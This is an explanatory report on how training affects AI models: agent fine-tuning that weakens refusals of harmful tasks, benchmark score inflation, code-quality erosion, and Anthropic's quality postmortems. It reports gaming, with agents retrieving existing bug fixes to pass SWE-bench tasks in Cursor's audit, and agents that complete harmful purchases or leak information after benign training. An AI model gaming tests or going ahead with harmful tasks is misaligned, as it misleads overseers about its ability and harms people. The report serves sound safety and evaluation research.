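Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on records of agents completing ordinary tasks. Three were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each had one version trained to browse the web and another trained to write and run code. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, were trained only on the coding data. The records contained nothing harmful, so they included no examples of refusing.

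The researchers measured skill with 165 web tasks, such as planning a route, and 124 simulated household tasks that an agent solves by writing code. To measure safety on the web, they built seven imitation websites and tested the agents on 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. The coding agents received 2,085 harmful requests, such as deleting a critical system file, and ran their code in an isolated environment.

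The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
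| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |

Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini's success rate rose from 50.8% to 83.9%, while its refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%. They report these changes as 33% and 17%, but those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the refusal rate fell by 84%.

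All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after training. Some of the increase came from fewer refusals, and some from fewer mistakes on the tasks they attempted. Gemini neither refused nor completed about 30% of the harmful requests before training, and 19% after. Its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 28 percentage points, of which about 17 match the fall in refusals and 11 the fall in failed attempts. For GPT-4o-mini, fewer failed attempts account for about three quarters of the rise. Qwen's web agent refused more often after training (8 tasks out of 63 instead of 2) but completed four times as many harmful tasks, because it had seemed fairly safe before mainly through being hardly able to use a website.

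*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also suggests that ability is part of the explanation. Agents given harmless written guidance, without further training, did better on ordinary tasks but took more unsafe actions when a request was harmful.

But greater ability doesn't explain why refusals fell. Llama's web agent refused 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and 5 afterwards. This is interference, like the rise in invented tools in *The Reasoning Trap*. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini refused nearly as many harmful tasks after training as before, while becoming much better at coding tasks.

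### The first words of an answer

Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to how an answer begins. Before training, every refusal by Llama on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". The agents in the training records begin with an action, such as choosing a link to click. After learning from these records, Llama was much more likely to begin with an action, even on harmful tasks, and a model that has begun a task tends to continue with it.

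The model apparently still detected harmful requests. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and gives a positive score for signs of harm. The score for Llama's agent averaged 6.1 over the text of the harmful web requests but was −4.9 at the last token before the answer. The other two open models showed the same pattern.

If that is right, a different opening might bring refusals back without retraining. When the researchers made Llama's web agent start every answer with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They developed a method called PING to find a more selective opening. GPT-4o proposes several sentences, a program scores each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks, and GPT-4o uses the best as examples for the next round. A typical high-scoring sentence says that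 the agent will help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones.

With PING, the coding agents' refusal rates rose by about 45 percentage points on average, while their success on ordinary tasks fell by about two points. Gemini refused 69% of the harmful requests, far more than before its agent training. Llama and Qwen still refused only about a third.

Llama's web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks with a safety sentence at the start of its answer, but 14% with the sentence at the end of the user's request. This supports the explanation based on the answer's first words. The researchers couldn't control how Gemini and GPT-4o-mini began their answers, so they added the sentence to the request instead, and both models refused much more often. That makes it unlikely that the first words are the whole explanation for those models.

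### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that models kept most of what they had learned from safety training after further training to be helpful. Most of the requests in the study were legitimate but could be handled dangerously by an agent. In one, a user asked for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient but didn't specify the amount. Before safety training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

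The requests came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks. One AI model acts as the agent, another simulates its tools, and a third gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored poorly on safety from the start, because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to behave safely at first and then get worse.

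Plaut therefore trained the models for safety first and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimization both times. Other copies received only one kind of training, both kinds in the opposite order, or both at once. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing, and never used the same AI judge to score a model's training examples and the trained model itself.

The main measure compares the safety scores of three copies of a model:

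persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) ÷ (safety only − helpfulness only)

Suppose a model scores 1.2 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.4 after safety training alone, and 2.2 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The persistence is (2.2 − 1.2) ÷ (2.4 − 1.2), or about 83%. In the actual experiment, persistence averaged 84%. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived, depending on the training settings.

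Plaut considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much of the safety training. It recovered only a little of the helpfulness that the models had lost during safety training, and training that weak would also do little damage to what the models had learned earlier.

Across all the training methods, the more a model gained in safety, the more it tended to lose in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training for both qualities together didn't produce a model that was good at both, though it used far fewer examples. GPT-5 was good at both, scoring about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.6 for safety with one of the judges.

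### Why the results differ

Plaut sees these results as compatible with earlier work, because refusing a harmful request differs from handling a legitimate one carefully. An agent could learn to ask about a missing dose and still agree to buy illegal goods. The safety training also differed. Hahm and colleagues relied on the training the models' developers had done, probably for chat, whereas Plaut trained the models on tasks very similar to those in the test.

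The later training examples may matter even more. Hahm and colleagues' models imitated agents that always went ahead with the task. In Plaut's examples, helpfulness was almost uncorrelated with safety, so training for helpfulness didn't consistently favor reckless behavior. Researchers could test this explanation by training Plaut's safety-trained models on Hahm and colleagues' coding records and then running both safety tests on the models.

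The training method could also affect how often models refuse harmful requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of test prompts that got harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points for two models trained to imitate worked solutions, and fell by about 3 points for models trained with verifiable rewards. The tests covered only chat, not actions taken with tools.

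Cho and colleagues also prove that training with verifiable rewards leaves safety unchanged if success and safety are statistically independent. But the proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover the possibility that training on coding tasks changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

Training search agents with reinforcement learning can weaken their refusal of harmful requests. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models a search tool made them up to twice as likely to produce harmful answers. Rewarding them only for answering ordinary questions correctly raised the rate to up to three times that of the original models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that similar training left ordinary refusal rates unchanged but made refusals less robust to adversarial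 prompts.

The problem also appears in larger models. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on harmless records of tool use. Afterward, the rate at which it leaked information to pursue a goal rose from 4.6% to 15.5% in a test of that behavior. However, this test measures misconduct by the agent itself, not failure to refuse a user.

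### When a broken model looks safe or unsafe

Some measured changes in safety come from models that no longer give sensible answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One training dataset consisted of multiple-choice science questions, which the models learned to answer with a single letter. Some models then answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter too.

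Llama Guard 3, an AI model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labeled many replies of just the letter C as unsafe, even though they contained no dangerous advice. For Qwen3 4B, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, but much of this increase reflected a loss of ability rather than a greater willingness to help with harm.

Incoherence can also make a model look safe. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite Guardian, an IBM model that screens requests to other AI systems, on harmless instructions. Its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero, but its output was incoherent, so it didn't comply with any of them either. The model would look completely unsafe if judged only by how often it refused, but perfectly safe if judged only by how often it gave harmful answers.

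Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the model's answers are coherent and whether it can still do its task. Incoherent answers are less likely to have distorted Hahm and colleagues' results, because an agent that produces nonsense can't complete a purchase on a test website.

Results also depend on when in training a model is tested. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally became more harmful during the first one or two passes through the training data, then safer in later passes. Hahm and colleagues made only one pass, so more training might have restored some refusals, though their data were very different from those Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. The choice of prompts can reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

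### What protection can cost

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning. It compares a model's weights before and after its original instruction and safety training, and treats the difference as the direction of safe behavior. It then adjusts any fine-tuning update that points too far away from this direction.

The table gives accuracy on the training subject, then the rate of harmful answers, both in percent. The researchers tried several training settings, so the table shows the safest protected version and the most accurate one.

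| Model and subject | No protection | Safest protected version | Most accurate protected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

The safest version of Llama lost 19 points of accuracy in mathematics. Another version lost less than one point and still gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as the unprotected model. Qwen3 4B improved on both measures, while Qwen3 8B got worse on both. A developer therefore can't assume that protection will lower accuracy, or that it will reduce harmful answers. If protection does lower accuracy, a lab competing on benchmarks has a reason to use less of it.

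### How closely this resembles a leading lab's training

Hahm and colleagues' experiment closely resembles what a company does when it adapts a finished model to its own tasks. That company may have no safety data and may test only whether the agent works.

A lab that builds a model has more control over the order and mixture of its training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters reasoning problems and the rest general requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that this stage started again from the base model, which had no safety training to lose. Safety training came later, as part of a final stage of reinforcement learning.

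For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each subject and combined them into one model by distillation. A specialist in agentic work might become less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Hahm and colleagues' models did. Whether the final model did too would depend on which specialist it learned from on those requests.

Zhan and colleagues ran a small version of such mixed training. They combined ordinary questions with harmful requests, rewarded the model for answering the harmful ones safely but still helpfully, for example by explaining the law, and penalized unsafe search queries. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful answers by more than 90% and kept accuracy on ordinary questions close to that of the agent trained for accuracy alone. If a lab can prevent the damage this easily, a product that refuses too little would be evidence of neglect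 as much as of interference.

OpenAI's released models show little sign of such a decline. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than its predecessor and is better at most agentic tasks. In Plaut's tests on ToolEmu, graded by a Qwen model, GPT-5 scored 2.62 for safety, compared with 1.77 for the older GPT-4.1, and the two were about equally helpful. GPT-5.2's safety score was slightly lower than GPT-5's, at 2.40, but each model attempted the 144 tasks only once. These results come from finished models, so OpenAI's agent training may have weakened safe behavior that later safety training restored.

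## Coding benchmarks and the quality of code

Coding benchmarks measure code rather than prose, retrieval or refusals, but training for them may not improve even a model's code. The score may be inflated, meaning that it rose more than the model's ability did. The gain may be real but fail to carry over to other kinds of programming. Or the model may pass more tests while writing code that is harder to maintain than its predecessor's, which would be a loss of quality. There is strong evidence of inflated scores in leading models. The evidence of gains that don't carry over comes mostly from small models, and the evidence that code quality has fallen is mixed.

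### Bugs with public repairs

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other labs to do the same. One reason was that the original bug fixes are public, and models had been trained on some of them. The other was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

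OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. Yet Anthropic kept reporting the benchmark, and two months later it reported a score of 87.6% for Opus 4.7. At that score, Opus 4.7 failed about 62 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 20 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests would require, or remembered details of the original repairs, which would not help it with a new bug.

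OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. Some of its tests are too strict, while others check too little and let incomplete repairs pass, so scores can be too low or too high. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, for which people wrote new problems instead of collecting bugs that programmers had already fixed, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed".

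### Cursor's audit

An agent can also find an existing fix while working on a task. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports on an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own models. Cursor used an AI model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. In 63% of the successful runs, the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the projects' histories, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

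Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it competes with Anthropic for programmers' business and the post promotes private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Cursor reported that its own model had the largest drop, which makes the audit more credible.

Opus 4.8 usually didn't need to look up the answer. It succeeded on about 637 of the 731 tasks and looked up the repair in about 400 of those. The restrictions lowered its total by about 103. If all the lost successes were among the 400, Opus could still solve roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the repair.

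Cursor also tested three generations of Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. All ran at maximum effort:

| Model | Standard score | With restrictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

Opus 4.8's standard score was 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6's. The gap was 6 points when access to project histories and the internet was restricted, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on that access. The pattern was weaker in OpenAI's models, with a difference of 3.4 points for GPT-5.5.

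These differences may overstate the inflation, because the restrictions also kept agents from reading documentation online, but they leave out any repairs that a model remembers from training. Jain adds that agents looked for existing repairs more often when told to keep working without stopping. The remaining six points suggest that Anthropic's models got better at fixing bugs, but by less than the published scores implied.

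### Seven models trained to fix bugs

Even a real gain on SWE-bench may not make a model better at other programming. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. All their tasks use code from Django, a framework for building websites. Django accounts for 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a model trained for that benchmark should do well on theirs.

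Each task involves one method, a small named piece of a program. The model must write a missing method from its description, finish a half-written one, or find and fix a broken one using an error report. To grade the answers, the researchers made each method return nothing and recorded which of Django's own tests then failed. An answer is correct if it passes all of those tests. The suite has 359 methods, at least half of which have four lines or fewer.

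Shibaev and colleagues tested seven checkpoints on these tasks and on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Other developers had trained the checkpoints on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style bugs. The table shows how many percentage points each checkpoint gained or lost compared with the model it was trained from.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
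|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

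All seven models improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified. Of the other 28 results, 18 were declines and 10 were gains, none of them larger than five points. Surprisingly, six of the seven got worse at repairing a method, the task most like SWE-bench.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since a score near 60% on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The results also aren't independent, because the first four checkpoints in the table started from the same model. If that model's score on the repair task was high by chance, all four would seem to have got worse. The large drops are too big to be due to chance.

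These losses are a trade-off, but about 47% of the lost answers were formatting errors rather than programming errors. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its answer in the markers that its usual scaffold requires, so the grading program couldn't read it. The other 53% contained programming mistakes, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result.

The tests also put these checkpoints at a disadvantage, because they had learned to work in many steps through a scaffold but had to answer in a single reply. When Shibaev and colleagues gave two models a scaffold and ten steps to write each missing method, SWE-agent-LM-32B got 39.6% right, compared with 8.6% for the model it was trained from. The training did carry over to a new task when the model could use familiar tools. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about the same as the original model's 64.1% without any scaffold.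 Its developers seem to have taught it mainly to operate the scaffold, which is useful but different from writing better code.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained two models on one Django task at a time. Each model improved on the task it had practiced, but 13 of the 18 results on other tasks got worse. After the larger model was trained to finish half-written methods, its score on that task rose from 60.2% to 74.7%, but its score on repairs fell from 47.4% to 24.5%. Evidently, narrow training of any kind, not just training for SWE-bench, can interfere with related skills.

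Leading labs train on a much broader mixture, and their models show a different pattern. Mainly to check that the tasks were solvable, Shibaev and colleagues ran several commercial models on them:

| Model | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 78.3% | 61.0% |

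GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on all three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on two but scored seven points lower on repairs, a drop about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Django's code is public, so these models may have memorized some of the answers. Still, if competition on SWE-bench had improved only SWE-bench performance, most of these scores should have stayed flat.

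### What maintainers would accept

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. When maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to accept a change, they also consider whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models with high scores often produced changes that human maintainers would not have accepted. In real projects, contributors can usually revise a rejected change after reading the maintainer's comments, so a model whose change was rejected might still have been able to meet the standard.

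FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, tries to measure this standard directly. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and listed what they would require of a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets, including optional ones such as style. Programs check some requirements, and AI models judge others.

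One task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the solution would pass an ordinary test. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The solution failed because the maintainer had made it an essential requirement that all warning text go through the function.

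Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in showing that code quality is an unsolved problem, though its own product would face the same test. More importantly, these scores don't show whether models are getting better or worse. Cognition picked difficult tasks, so models could improve steadily from one to the next and still score low.

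Version 1.1 of the benchmark also accounts for the problem that Cursor found. Runs that consulted an existing solution score zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

Most benchmarks judge a single change and then discard the code, so a model's score doesn't suffer if its design makes the next change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to keep building on its own code. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. The agent starts each new stage with its earlier code but without the earlier conversation. The instructions specify what the program must do but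 never how to organize it.

The researchers measure two kinds of deterioration. The first, which they call erosion, occurs when an agent keeps adding special cases to a few functions until they become hard to understand. They give each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with each "if" or similar decision. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67. If the agent split the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero.

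The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski gives an example from a program for evaluating electronic circuits. Claude Opus 4.5 needed a version of a function it had already written, but with one extra allowed value. It copied the whole function, changed a few lines and never merged the two versions, while the file grew from 627 to 5,204 lines.

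None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved every stage of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects written by people, and verbosity averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so some deterioration is normal. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because their default instructions were to solve the problem, with no mention of quality, while people had chosen to publish the open-source projects and often to maintain them for years.

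When the researchers asked for clean code and listed habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than in the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The model evidently could write cleaner code but didn't by default. As in the MIT experiment, where a model rewarded only for passing tests learned to rewrite whole programs, nothing in the test favored a neater solution.

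The instructions that made the code cleaner also lowered GPT-5.5's share of solved stages from 14.8% to 9.2% and raised the cost of each stage by about 11%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the same instructions reduced erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 and left the share of solved stages unchanged, so the loss isn't inevitable. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated as the agents extended it.

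### Newer models compared

Whether quality has declined depends on how successive models compare. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that helps fund the benchmark, includes models released since the original experiments:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Stages solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
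| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but here it solved slightly fewer stages and wrote slightly worse code. This suggests that a leading model's gains can also fail to carry over. However, Opus 4.7 cost about two thirds as much to run, and the declines are small enough to be chance with only 36 problems. Opus 5.5 solved more stages than Opus 4.7, with less erosion and verbosity, even at medium effort.

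The best evidence of a real loss is that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more eroded and more verbose code than GPT-5.5. The difference in reasoning effort probably doesn't explain this, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote less eroded code at higher effort. But different instructions could explain it. Snorkel AI doesn't list the instructions for each run, and changing the instructions alone moved GPT-5.5's erosion by 0.28, more than the difference between the two models. In the next generation, GPT-6 Sol's code was more eroded than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while GPT-6 Astra's was less eroded than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less verbose than the average human project. If training for coding benchmarks steadily damaged code quality, Astra and Opus 5.5 should have continued the decline.

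## Declines caused by product settings and faults

Instructions affect a model's work in ordinary products as well as on benchmarks. Most people who use a chatbot or coding agent never see the instructions the company adds to their requests, or the systems that run the model, so they can't tell when either has changed. Anthropic has twice investigated complaints about Claude, confirmed that quality had fallen, and traced the decline to causes other than training.

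### Three faults in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributed this to three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

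A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). Anthropic's errors weren't random, though. After one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too, so one user could get many bad responses in a session while another noticed no problem.

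The second fault began on August 25 with a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until August 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The third fault affected how Claude's systems chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one at random from the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates the calculation into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the single most likely token. For example, if "Paris" has a 95% probability after "The capital of France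 is" and the system drops it, the answer has to continue with one of the tokens that share the other 5%.

A workaround had been hiding this bug since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug affected Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

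### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Benchmarks are poor at detecting a fault that affects few requests. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score on a test of single questions by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. On a 500-question test, chance alone can easily move the score by two points. McAllister adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, an agent that writes a line with a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass the test.

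Anthropic's engineers also had trouble investigating the three faults, which produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs". It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would occur.

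Not everyone thought more such tests were the right remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program. A unit test could check that the system keeps the most likely token, without anyone judging whether Claude's answers had become worse. But the compiler bug appeared only under certain conditions, so a simple unit test might have missed it too.

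### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next episode involved deliberate changes to a product. On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which identified three causes:

| Change | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in Anthropic's tests |
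| Faulty clearing of earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The second change was meant to save money when users returned to old sessions. Anthropic's servers temporarily store text they have already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the stored copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation by deleting Claude's old reasoning. This should have happened once, but a fault repeated the deletion at every later turn in the session. The record available to Claude still included its edits but not its reasons for making them. The fault also kept the servers from reusing stored text,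 which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic added the instruction to write less because Opus 4.7 was wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, the company ran broader tests, removing one line of its instructions at a time, and found that the word limits had apparently made the code worse, with the 3% drop appearing in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained, so the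 exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a similar result in two models is less likely to be chance than a result in one.

If Anthropic's list is complete, few new problems should have appeared between April 10 and April 16, when none of the three changes was in effect. Daily complaint counts could test this, although people who hadn't updated Claude Code might still have encountered the reasoning fault.

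Anthropic reversed all three changes without replacing a model, whereas OpenAI had to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o to remove its flattery. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models had not caused those problems.

### How a lower default effort looks to users

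Reasoning effort controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before reporting back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At lower effort, an agent might change a function without first reading the other files that use it. A programmer who has to fix the result will naturally think the model has got worse, especially since the model's name hasn't changed.

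Lower effort saves money because the model generates fewer reasoning tokens, which take computing power and are billed as output. Opus 4.6 cost developers $25 per million output tokens, so if a hypothetical task took 40,000 tokens at high effort and 24,000 at medium, its price would fall from $1.00 to $0.60. Developers who pay by the token would keep that saving. Many Claude Code users pay a fixed subscription instead, so Anthropic saves on computing and subscribers can do more work before reaching their limits.

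Many users suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut costs or free up computing power for its next model, Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic denied this, saying that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen, and that medium effort was much faster. Outsiders can't check the motive, but Anthropic also listed longer-lasting usage limits as a benefit, and those limits exist because computing power is scarce and expensive.

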